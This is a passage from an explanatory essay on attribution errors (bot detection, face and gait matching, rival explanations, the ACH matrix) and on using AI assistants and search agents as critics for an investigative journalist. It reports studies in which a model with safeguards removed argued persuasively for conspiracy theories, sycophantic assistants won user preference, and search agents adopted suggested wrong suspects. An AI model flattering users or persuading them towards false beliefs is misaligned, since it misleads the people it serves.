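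In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard. Staff had worked out which accounts were on the list, and Yoel Roth, later the company's head of trust and safety, had concluded that many belonged to real people, often American conservatives. Taibbi presented the dashboard as a fraud that had helped discredit ordinary political speech.

The Alliance replied that it had never claimed all the accounts were bots or under Russian control. Its published method also covered people who repeated pro-Russian themes of their own accord, perhaps without knowing it. It said journalists had ignored this distinction despite its attempts to correct them.

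Roth's finding doesn't contradict the Alliance's method, because a list that deliberately includes sympathisers will contain many real people. But a topic's popularity on such a list can't show that Russia is promoting it, since the sympathisers may have taken it up by themselves. The Alliance also kept the list secret, so outsiders couldn't find out what share of the accounts had any tie to Russia. Twitter could investigate because it had the accounts' private data.

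A more recent claim concerned a restaurant chain. In August 2025, Cracker Barrel removed the picture of a man beside a barrel from its logo, and brought it back within days after an outcry. PeakMetrics, a company that analyses online narratives, flagged about 45% of a sample of early posts on X as likely bot activity. A share of flagged posts isn't yet a share of bots. If a detector catches a share *c* of bot posts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share of bot posts is

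$$\frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{c - f}$$

If 45% of posts are flagged, a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% imply that about 44% of the posts came from bots. If the false positive rate is 33%, as Gallwitz and Kreil found for news agency staff, the estimate drops to 21%. If it is 45%, false positives alone could account for all the flagged posts. Angry customers who repeat the same slogan may well look more automated than usual, so a false positive rate measured in calmer conversations could be too low for them.

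Even an accurate estimate of the share of posts written by bots wouldn't show that bots started the outcry, because they may have joined it once it was popular. It also wouldn't show how many people were angry, since one busy account can write hundreds of posts. A company under attack also has an obvious reason to prefer to believe that its critics aren't real.

### From a match to a name

Bot-hunters who make these mistakes may insult a stranger, but someone who matches faces or gaits can get one arrested. Suppose that one of 50,000 people in a database committed a crime, and the software always matches the culprit but also wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand. A search of the whole database would return the culprit and about 50 innocent people. If an investigator picks one of them, the chance that she has the right person is

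$$\frac{1}{1 + 49{,}999 \times 0.001} \approx 2\%$$

The software wrongly matches only one innocent person in a thousand, but a matched person still has about a 50 in 51 chance of being innocent. Lawyers call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match as worthless because it is probably wrong. The match is well worth following up because it raised the probability that this is the right person from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 51, but that is still a very poor reason for an arrest.

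The same match is much more likely to be correct if other evidence has already narrowed the list of suspects. If she knows that the culprit was one of 100 people in a building and searches only those 100, a match is right about 91% of the time. If she had good independent reasons to give one suspect a 10% probability before running any comparison, a match would raise it to about 99%.

Reasons to believe a match have to come from somewhere other than the search. Once an investigator has a name from the database, she can usually find another detail that seems to fit, such as a grey jacket or a cousin in the right city. She should count that detail only to the extent that it is rare among the other 50 people who matched. She also has to allow for the culprit not being in the database, as in the Madrid fingerprint case. Every match would then be false.

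A "94% match" contains none of the numbers needed for this calculation. It may be a similarity score on the software company's own scale, which isn't a probability. It could also mean that the software was right in 94% of test comparisons. If that implies a 6% false positive rate, a search of 50,000 people would wrongly match about 3,000. Blaze News reported a 94% match based on a person's walk. If one in ten innocent people of similar build would score that high, the likelihood ratio is at most 10, and a suspect whose probability of guilt started at 1% would rise to about 9% at most.

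She also can't simply multiply a gait match by a match on height and build. All three depend partly on leg length, so a stranger who matches on one is more likely to match on the others. Multiplying them would count some of the same evidence twice, as with the account that posted 150 times a day.

### When the assistant doesn't have the base rate

People often ignore base rates, even in medicine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of breast-cancer screening, where about 7% of women who test positive have cancer because only 1% of those screened have it.

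Early research suggests that language models could make the same mistake. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *BASIL* (2025) cites another study in which models' belief updates departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did. These results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which should easily solve the 10,000-account problem when the prompt contains all the numbers.

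A journalist who asks an assistant whether an account is a bot is unlikely to supply the base rate. She will paste in the profile and mention that a detector gave it 0.9. To answer well, the assistant has to notice that the base rate is missing, estimate it for comparable accounts and explain how much the answer depends on it. Correctly solving a textbook problem that supplies the base rate doesn't show that the assistant would do this unprompted.

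*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a consistency test that an investigator could adapt. The researchers tell a model that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and ask how likely each arrangement is. They ask again after adding that one of the two recently performed surgery, then ask what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule links the three answers, so a mismatch shows that the model isn't reasoning consistently. For a suspected bot, the investigator would ask how common bots are among similar accounts, how often bots and humans show a given feature, and how likely this account is to be a bot. If the assistant answers 5%, then 90% and 10%, and then "very likely", she can tell that the answers are inconsistent without knowing whether the account is a bot, because the first three figures imply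 a probability of about 32%.

The wording of the request can also hide the problem. Suppose she asks only for signs of automation, and the assistant checks a list of 12, such as a name that ends in digits, a missing photo or posts at night. If each sign independently appears in 20% of human accounts and 50% of bot accounts, 44% of humans and 98% of bots will show at least three. Finding at least three signs has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2, which raises a 5% probability that an account is a bot to about 10%. As with the four clues out of ten, the assistant's report would still look damning because it would leave out the absent signs.

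Some popular signs are even weaker. Elmas found automatically generated names, which end in a long string of digits, on 9.6% of the accounts that people checked and 8.8% of active accounts in general. Because such names are common among ordinary users, an assistant that reports one should also report how common they are.

La Gatta and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing what happens when someone asks a model to find bots. The larger Mistral model flagged nearly every account, while a smaller one caught only 9% of the bots. The prompts included examples and asked for a classification, not just a list of suspicious signs. Still, the results differed so much that an investigator can't interpret "this looks like a bot" until she has tested the same assistant, with the same prompt, on a batch of accounts she knows belong to ordinary people.

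## Using the assistant to argue against the favoured explanation

An assistant that readily writes the case against the neighbour's intelligence agency will argue just as readily that the agency is innocent, so the journalist could use it to test her theory. She could ask what else would explain Harbour Notes, and send a search agent to look for documents that contradict the theory.

### Why a model might make a good critic

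Human critics have weaknesses that a model lacks. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, review research on devil's advocates, people asked to argue against a group's preferred view. These advocates may be less persuasive than sincere dissenters because they don't believe their own arguments, and some worry about whether the group will still accept them. A language model has no colleagues to offend, gains nothing if the agency turns out to be guilty, and can produce a tenth rival explanation as easily as the first.

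A model isn't neutral just because it has no stake in the result. In the police-report experiment, ChatGPT leaned towards prosecution even when the user was a defence lawyer. According to MITRE's *Intelligence After Next*, AI systems help intelligence analysts find supporting evidence but do little to help them find contradictory evidence. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) proposes that national security organisations use models designed to act as a "Chief Skeptic". Investigators can already ask an ordinary model to be more critical, and several teams have tested whether this works.

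### Two instructions from human studies

*Failing to Falsify* describes an automated version of Wason's number game. The researchers gave a model three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between guessing the rule and proposing another set of numbers. Each starting set fitted four different rules, so the model had to test its guess to find the right one. The researchers ran 80 games with each of eleven set-ups. Six set-ups used a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Three models played both with and without it.

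All eleven models mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess, trying between 0.14 and 0.72 conflicting sets for each fitting one. Turning on reasoning mode didn't correct this in Qwen3-32B. The model found the rule more often (41% instead of 33%), but its ratio of conflicting to fitting sets fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one feature of the example, make a set with the opposite feature, and check whether it still fits the rule. Suppose the first set is 12, −36, −36 and the model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. Without the instruction, it might test 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, and get "yes" both times. If it instead tests 2, 4, 6, a "yes" shows that the guess was wrong.

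The other instruction, "dual goal", asks the model to find two rules, one for sets that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other sets, called MED. The same approach helped people in the research Klayman and Ha reviewed. A set that gets a "no" is now an example of MED, so testing such sets is useful for finding the second rule.

The following averages come from the study's results for each set-up.

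| Set-ups | No added instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The study's summary gives an average improvement from 42% to 56%, which matches only the six of eleven set-ups that used reasoning, where the gains were statistically clear. Without reasoning, thinking in opposites helped a little and the dual goal made the average worse, perhaps because a model that answers at once can't keep track of two rules. Although the models tested were well behind today's, the results are encouraging for investigators because most leading models now reason before answering.

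Developers might also be able to train models to look for alternatives without being reminded. The researchers trained the small Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the opposites instruction. Without any reminder, it then solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems within six attempts, up from 33%. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no clear gain in mathematics.

The journalist could apply rough versions of both instructions to an attribution. To think in opposites, she could take a feature that seems telling, such as posting in office hours, and ask whether some known agency accounts post at night. If many do, the feature matters less than she thought. For the dual goal, she could ask the assistant to describe a typical sympathiser's account in as much detail as a typical agency account. But she won't get a truthful answer after every test, as the models and Wason's students did.

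### Telling a search agent to look for counter-evidence

Search agents are a harder test of these instructions because they have to find their own evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with fictional documents, several agents became much less accurate when the user suggested a wrong suspect. The researchers repeated that condition with six of the models, adding one line to the agent's instructions. In one version, they told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. In another, they told it to open at least one source supporting each candidate it had seen.

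All figures in the table are percentage points. The last three columns compare agents that had the extra line with agents that had the same wrong suspicion but no extra line.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suspicion | Accuracy after "search against" | Runs that opened counter-evidence after "search against" | Accuracy after "read both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 |
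| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 |

A one-sentence instruction reversed nearly all of the damage for Sol and about two-thirds of it for Luna and Qwen3-Next. These three had failed to find or open the counter-evidence, and the instruction led them to it. The instruction to "read both sides" helped them less. An agent whose searches have returned only one candidate can follow that instruction without finding a rival.

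With the instruction, GLM-5's accuracy rose by more than the wrong suspicion had lowered it. GLM-5 opened counter-evidence about as often as before, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. The instruction may also have fixed a problem unrelated to the suspicion, because GLM-5 had declined to choose an author in about a fifth of runs even when the user named nobody.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate, and Xiao and Yu don't establish why. The instruction may apply to whichever answer is leading at the time. If MiniMax had already settled on the right author, it would have searched for evidence against him, and every fictional world contained three documents that supplied it. An investigator therefore can't assume that an agent's conclusion is better just because its log shows that it read both sides.

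These exploratory tests used only wrong suspicions, so an instruction that made an agent doubt anything the user suggested would have done very well. When the suspicion is right, the same instruction might lead the agent away from the truth, and nobody has measured how often. If it lowered Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 10 points in those cases, it would still be worth using unless the investigator's suspicions were right more than 70% of the time.

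### Keeping rival causes on record

An agent may follow the single-sentence instructions above once and then drop them. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built the search for rival explanations into a program. Their Solution Investigator Agent diagnoses faulty machines by questioning the user. In their running example, a water pump sometimes fails to start because its starting capacitor is worn.

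The agent works as follows:

1. It interviews the user, one question at a time, and proposes a cause.
2. A separate set of model calls keeps a list of possible causes, each with a weight for how plausible it is. The agent can add a cause later, but only by citing the answer that supports it.
3. Before weighing each answer from the interview, the agent works out what observation would weaken the leading cause. If the leader is a permanent blockage, that could be the pump delivering water normally once it is running.
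4. If the interview and the list point to different causes, the agent asks a question whose answer should distinguish them. If they agree, it looks for a rival that no question has yet challenged.
5. A final check compares the two diagnoses under the labels A and B. The one from the list wins only if a cited observation favours it and passes a separate verification.

After each informative answer, the program updates the weight $w_i$ of every cause on the list:

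$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is how well the answer fits cause *i*. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the values of $\phi$ come from a language model's rough judgement, and the program limits each value to at most twice any other. A single answer can therefore at most double the odds of one cause against another, and an answer of "I don't know" leaves the odds unchanged.

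The agent also separates what users have observed from what they believe. It treats "The pump hums but does not start" as an observation, and "I think the valve is faulty" only as a cause to consider.

Marozzo and Liò tested the agent on 100 solved cases from technical forums, with another model playing the user. Scores out of 100 measured how close each diagnosis came to the solution reported in the forum. The agent averaged 79.2, compared with 67.3 for a model that answered directly and 72.8 for one that reasoned and asked questions without the extra structure. The confidence intervals around these scores overlap. Removing the search for weakening observations lowered the agent's score to 74.0, and removing the final check lowered it to 76.0. Removing the weight updates lowered the score by less than a point, so the search and the final check seem to have mattered much more than the updates.

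The best cause on the agent's list scored 89.2 on average, 10 points more than the one it chose. The agent often listed a better explanation than the one it selected, so a journalist who gets a good list of rival explanations from her assistant still has to work out which one is right.

In a further test, the user suggested a plausible but wrong cause in ten of the cases. The average score fell from 80.0 to 76.0, and the agent adopted the suggested cause twice. With ten cases, the true adoption rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test included no other system, so it doesn't show whether the design resists a misleading user better than an ordinary assistant would.

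Several parts of the procedure carry over to attributions. A journalist can record her suspicion as a guess, ask what would weaken it, and hide the suspects' names in the final comparison. But a pump's owner wants a correct diagnosis and can say whether the motor hums, while whoever runs Harbour Notes has reasons to stay hidden and could plant evidence against someone else. The agent also had to name a single cause in every case, whereas an honest attribution often has to end with "unknown".

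### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

A critic also has to persuade the investigator. The best evidence that a model can do this comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. These theories are attributions too, because they name a secret group behind an event. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI then answered their reasons with evidence. On average, belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another, which are unusually large effects for an attempt to correct a belief.

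In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used two experiments with 2,193 Americans to investigate why this worked. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. It also persisted when they replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. The effect weakened greatly only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning.

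This suggests that a short, specific list of counter-evidence may persuade an investigator as much as a long argument would. She would know that she had asked for the criticism, but in the experiment people's beliefs still changed when they knew the AI's purpose.

The same technique can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

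When the model was told to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. An automated fact-check rated only about 6% of the model's main claims for the theories as clearly false, so much of the 4.6-point increase may have come from true statements that favoured one side. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

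In all these experiments, the researchers decided which way the model would argue. They could choose well because the fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. An investigator has to make that choice without knowing whether her theory is true. If the agency does run Harbour Notes, the model's arguments could talk her out of a correct attribution. The accuracy instruction should offer some protection, but too few of the theories were true to show how much.

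The amount of available evidence is another difference. Scientists and journalists have written at length about the moon landings, and a model can draw on all of it, but hardly anyone has written about Harbour Notes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the conversations to events that are still developing. This is closer to the position of someone who had to judge the accusation against the Brown University student before police identified the gunman.

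### Critics for groups and intelligence analysts

Newsrooms and intelligence agencies usually make attributions in groups, and every member may favour the same explanation. Chiang and colleagues tested AI devil's advocates with groups of people recruited online, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a private prediction, saw an AI system's prediction and discussed the case with the others before deciding.

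The researchers had deliberately left some defendants out of the AI's training data. The AI was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier crimes. A separate chatbot built on GPT-3.5 then acted as devil's advocate, challenging the AI's prediction in some groups and the majority's opinion in others. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part throughout.

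Groups made better use of the AI's advice when the chatbot challenged that advice and kept responding to their arguments. They improved mainly on cases like those in the AI's training data, not on the unfamiliar ones where the AI was weakest. Challenging the majority's opinion had no significant effect on how well groups used the advice.

This is more encouraging for investigators whose suspect was suggested by a machine, as in Madrid and Florida, than for those who chose one themselves. GPT-3.5 was weak at arguing by today's standards, so a newer model might be more effective against a human majority. But role-played dissent tends to fail partly because it is insincere, and objections made on instruction are no more sincere coming from a model than from a person.

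IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has a larger project with similar aims. Its *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) explains the need for the project with the case of "Curveball", a source who fabricated nearly all of the information that US intelligence had about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored the evidence against him. IARPA wanted software that would work like a grammar checker while an analyst drafts a report. It would suggest evidence she hadn't considered, including contrary evidence, and point out weaknesses in her reasoning.

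IARPA asked for proposals in early 2023 and planned for the work to last nearly four years. Its *REASON* page describes an independent team that will test whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports, but it gives no results. The project shows that an intelligence agency takes the idea seriously, though it isn't yet evidence that the idea works.

### Objections that cost nothing

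An assistant told to argue against a theory will do so whether or not the theory is wrong, so a fluent case against the agency's guilt is no more informative than a fluent case for it.

Weak objections can do harm. If the assistant offers five weak alternatives and the investigator dismisses them all, she may feel that her theory has passed a test. How much more confident she should be depends on how well the assistant finds flaws. Suppose it finds a serious objection to 30% of wrong theories and to 5% of right ones. When it finds none, the likelihood ratio in favour of the theory is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which raises a probability of 10% to only about 13%.

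A study in the *Proceedings of the 12th Argument Mining Workshop* found that models performed worse when forced to defend assigned positions, because they stuck to flawed arguments, and better when they could revise their answers in response to opposing views. The task was choosing premises for arguments, which differs considerably from an investigation, but the result suggests that asking an assistant to reconsider its conclusion after each piece of counter-evidence would work better than having it always argue the opposing side.

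Adding more models won't help much if they share the same faults. Kim and Torr (2025) warn in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* that a debate between similar models can become an echo chamber, in which the majority view wins even when it is wrong. Their alternative uses one model. They record its internal activations for pairs of prompts that differ only in stance, such as asking what evidence "supports" or "challenges" a claim, and average the differences. They then add varying amounts of that average to the activations while the model answers, and combine the results. This consistently reduced the effect of slanted prompts and matched or beat debate with far less computation.

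Users of commercial products can't adjust a model's activations, but the journalist can make a crude version of the comparison by asking for evidence for her favoured explanation in one conversation and evidence against it in another. A second model is more likely to have different faults if it comes from a different developer.

### Rivals that explain everything

Models can invent explanations as easily as facts. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in a CIA journal, Pfaff (2026) warns that they produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and worries that they may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations. Both could happen at once if an assistant produces ten variations on the most common explanation.

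Suppose the assistant suggests that a third country is imitating the agency. This theory explains every clue that points to the agency, because a perfect imitation would leave the same clues. But if the journalist initially thought it ten times less likely than the agency theory, and both fit the evidence equally well, it is still ten times less likely. The Solution Investigator Agent's rule for additions would help here, because it allows a new cause only if somebody's answer supports it.

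Asking for rival explanations can also help an investigator reach the conclusion she already wants. If she would prefer the agency to be innocent, she can keep asking for alternatives until she finds one she likes, much as someone who wants it to be guilty can keep asking until the assistant agrees.

A rival explanation may also implicate a real person. If the assistant names a local activist as an alternative suspect, the journalist has a new accusation to deal with, based only on her request for more options. She can reduce this risk by asking for kinds of people, such as "a local sympathiser", instead of names.

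### Users who switch the critic off

People tend to like assistants that agree with them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) notes that in studies of advice about personal conflicts, sycophancy increased users' preference for the assistant. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, people rated the AI that supported the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that challenged it, and rated its arguments as stronger, but they considered the two about equally unbiased.

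Among the groups Chiang and colleagues studied, those with an interactive critic of the AI's advice performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. An editor who asked staff whether such a tool was helping might therefore cancel it.

Some people don't mind being questioned by an assistant. Ten technically trained people tried the Solution Investigator Agent on their own problems and rated it 4.5 out of 5 for overall preference, compared with 3.0 for a model that answered directly. They found it slower but trusted its answers more. Perhaps people accept a critic more easily when they are solving a practical problem than when they are defending a theory. The sample was tiny, and nobody checked whether the participants' trust was justified.

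An investigator who decides on the critical steps before she starts will find it harder to drop them once she likes the answer. She should also keep the results outside the chat. *GroundWork* (2026) argues that chat interfaces give limited support for keeping claims linked to evidence as an analysis changes. It calls for an editable record that compares several claims at once and traces each piece of evidence to its source. A spreadsheet could do this, and the journalist would still have the sympathiser theory on record after closing the conversation that suggested it.

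### A prompt sequence for Harbour Notes

Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, though most of its steps come from the experiments above. The journalist has found that Harbour Notes posts during office hours in the neighbour's capital, which raised her probability for the agency from 10% to 18%. She writes down the 18% before opening the assistant.

1. **Observations only.** In a new conversation without her notes, she pastes in the posts and the registration record and writes: "List what this material shows, with a date or source for each item. Don't suggest who runs the account." This keeps her suspicion out of the record that every later step depends on.

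2. **Rivals.** "Describe four kinds of people or organisations that could have produced these items. Include ordinary ones, and don't name private individuals. For each, say which items would be surprising." The last request makes it harder for the assistant to offer a rival that merely fits everything.

3. **A test that could go either way.** "Which public records would probably look different if a foreign agency ran this account than if a local sympathiser did? Say what each explanation predicts." Suppose the assistant suggests the account's oldest posts. The journalist estimates that 70% of comparable accounts run by other people would contain old posts about local matters, but only 10% of agency accounts would.

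4. **A neutral search.** She gives a search agent this request: "Find the earliest available posts by Harbour Notes and list every subject they cover." The request names no suspect, so the agent has no reason to fill its queries with the agency's name.

5. **A search against both explanations.** "Search for evidence against the agency explanation, then make an equal effort to find evidence against the sympathiser explanation. List every query, including those that found nothing, and every relevant page you didn't open." Searching in both directions matters because Xiao and Yu tested their instruction only on wrong suspicions. The lists also let her check for narrow queries and unopened pages.

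6. **A blind comparison.** She gives the evidence to a model from another developer, in a new conversation, with the explanations labelled A and B and any wording that reveals her preference removed. "Which explanation does this evidence favour, if either? Which item matters most, and which items may share a source? 'Neither' is an acceptable answer."

The fourth step could raise or lower her probability. If the agent finds a 2019 complaint about a bus route, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one-seventh, and the probability that the agency runs the account falls from 18% to about 3%. If the old posts are available and none concerns local matters, the ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, and the probability rises to 40%. If the old posts are missing, she should leave the probability at 18%, unless she has reason to think that agencies delete old posts more often than other people do.

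Even at 40%, the agency probably does not run the account. She would then go back to the third step and ask for another record that the two explanations predict differently, such as who paid for the website.

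## Checks by people before a finding is published

Suppose the journalist has worked through those prompts, and her search agent has found a 2019 complaint about a bus route among Harbour Notes' oldest posts. She has a folder of evidence and an AI-written summary, and her editor wants to know whether the story can run. Newsrooms, police forces and intelligence agencies have several ways of checking a conclusion at this point. Some are decades old, but researchers have rarely tested them. By early 2020, psychologists had published at least 30 papers on bias in evaluating criminal cases, but only six described or tested a remedy.

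### A matrix of rival explanations

The best-known method for comparing explanations is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an eight-step procedure from the CIA. Heuer (1999) describes it in a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. The analyst lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see things differently, and then the evidence for and against each, including things she would expect to see but doesn't. She puts both into a matrix, deletes evidence that doesn't help her choose between explanations, and tries to reject explanations rather than prove one. Finally, she checks how far her conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, reports how likely all the explanations are, and names future events that would change her mind.

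The matrix has explanations across the top and evidence down the side, and the analyst fills it in row by row. Most people work down a single column, looking for support for their favourite explanation. Working across a row makes the analyst consider how well one piece of evidence fits every explanation. Evidence that fits them all has no diagnostic value, much like a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness she has.

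The matrix for Harbour Notes might look like this. A plus means the clue fits the explanation, and a minus means the clue counts against it. Heuer also suggests estimating how probable each clue would be if the explanation were true, so the cells include invented percentages.

| Evidence | The agency | A local sympathiser | Staff of a domestic party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the neighbour's arguments | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
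| Posts in office hours in the neighbour's capital | + (80%) | − (40%) | − (40%) |
| Links to a website registered in that capital | + (60%) | − (30%) | − (10%) |
| Complained about a local bus route in 2019 | − (10%) | + (70%) | + (70%) |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The top row does not help the journalist choose between the explanations, although it may be what first made her suspicious. Heuer would have her move it to a separate list to keep a record that she considered it.

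According to Heuer, the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Here that is the agency, but the percentages favour the sympathiser. Suppose the journalist started with probabilities of 10% for the agency, 60% for a sympathiser and 30% for party staff. If the clues are independent under each explanation, Bayes' rule gives the agency about 8%, the sympathiser 79% and the party 13%.

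Counting goes wrong here partly because it gives every minus the same weight. The bus complaint is seven times as probable under either rival as under the agency theory, while the office hours are only twice as probable under the agency theory as under its rivals. Counting also leaves out the starting probabilities. Even if all three explanations had started out equally probable, the sympathiser explanation would now have a probability of just over half, and the agency theory 30%. Heuer warns that the count is only a rough ranking and that the analyst must decide for herself, but a busy editor may well look only at the bottom row.

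### Tests of the matrix

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested ACH on 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom used it. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*, for which the US Navy had considered three causes: a crewman rammed the gunpowder in too hard, static electricity ignited it, or a sailor planted a device. They received the evidence in four rounds and said after each round how likely they thought each cause was.

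The researchers measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in a cause and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among people who had worked as analysts, ACH made no reliable difference (0.30 with it and 0.18 without). People mostly recognised which cause a clue supported, but gave the clue more weight if it supported the cause they favoured.

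The evidence that ACH helps novices is weaker than it looks. Seven novices used ACH and five didn't, but the statistical test treated their ratings as 63 and 45 separate observations. ACH users also rated each clue as it arrived, whereas the others rated all 60 at the end, when they had already formed a view. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that this timing mattered among the experienced analysts, but they didn't check the novices, the group in which the benefit appeared.

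A larger trial had more discouraging results. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave a half-day ACH course to half of a group of 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and received 12 clues, such as the man's language, with the probability of each clue for every tribe.

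The correct choice was a tribe with a 46% probability. Nine of the 25 ACH users chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Three of the 25 ACH users considered the population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. ACH does not account for base rates, so the training may have drawn analysts' attention away from them.

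ACH had some benefits. Its users were more likely to identify all 12 clues as relevant (23 against 17) and to consider which clues were diagnostic (20 against 8). But nine of them reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Only five followed the instruction to judge each tribe solely by the evidence against it, so the trial shows how well ACH works as analysts use it in practice, which may differ from how well it works when they follow it exactly.

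In some experiments, participants showed little bias to correct. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021) found that participants preferred questions that might clear the suspect, whether or not they had learned ACH. Those who had learned it also did not apply it properly.

The journalist could fix one fault in the matrix by adding a top row for how likely each explanation was before she saw any clues. Dhami and colleagues didn't test this, but it would let both her and her editor see the missing base rate. On the present evidence, the matrix is more useful as a record of what she considered than for calculating the answer.

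### Trying to prove the theory wrong

Listing rival explanations may not reduce bias, because people can list them without taking them seriously. In a 2009 experiment on mock criminal investigations, Barbara O'Brien found that participants became less biased when asked to explain how their chosen suspect might be innocent, while those who only had to name additional suspects remained as biased as before. Participants became more biased when they expected to have to persuade someone else of their theory. This is a risk in newsrooms, where journalists usually have to pitch a story before they finish investigating it.

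*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) tested two related instructions on 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real Dutch case from 2000, in which somebody attacked two children in a park in Schiedam and killed one. Police focused on a man with a history of approaching children. He confessed, and a court convicted him. Years later another man confessed, and DNA confirmed that he was the killer.

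The researchers varied what the officers had to do before and after they received new evidence. At first, some officers named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against him, while others reconstructed two possible versions of events. All of them then learned that the innocent man had clocked out of work too late to reach the park before 17:27. The crime was over by 17:34, so he would have had at most seven minutes to find the children, attack them and flee. Some officers then listed how this evidence supported their earlier answer, and others listed how it contradicted that answer.

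Neither instruction changed how guilty the officers thought the man was. In all four groups, the average rating was between 42 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. Officers who had worked in criminal investigation rated him about 9 points higher than the rest did, so experience with serious crime did not protect against bias.

The instructions did affect what the officers wanted to do next. Those who had reconstructed events proposed more steps to gather evidence about the crime itself and fewer focused on one suspect. Those who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could prove an assumption wrong. Each instruction also seemed to encourage the kind of step the other called for.

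This could matter a great deal in a real investigation, because an officer who asks the man's colleagues when he left may discover that he is innocent. But the participants never learned what their proposed steps would have revealed, so Lenz and colleagues can't say whether better steps would have led to better verdicts. The finding about next steps is also fragile, because two coders agreed on only 51% to 56% of the classifications, and most of the effects faded when the researchers left out officers who hadn't followed the instructions.

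The result on guilt isn't conclusive either, because the officers may have had no bias against the innocent man for the instructions to reduce. Among the 159 officers whose first answers clearly identified a likely culprit, more named the surviving 12-year-old victim than named him. The instructions were also brief, whereas the Dutch police method that inspired them guides investigators through a whole case.

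In the experiment with planted suspects, one sentence telling search agents to look for contrary evidence greatly improved several models' accuracy. Those agents could open a document that stated the right answer, whereas the officers had only an argument about timing. The journalist, too, will probably benefit more from looking for contradictions while she can still search than after she has finished. She could also use the Dutch order of questions and establish what Harbour Notes did, and when, before asking who runs it.

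### A reviewer who doesn't know the suspect

Asking a colleague for a fresh opinion helps less if the colleague already knows the investigator's conclusion. In 2007, José Kerstholt and Aletta Eikelboom asked independent crime analysts to assess a realistic investigation. The investigating team's working theory influenced the analysts who knew about it, even though their job was to take a fresh look.

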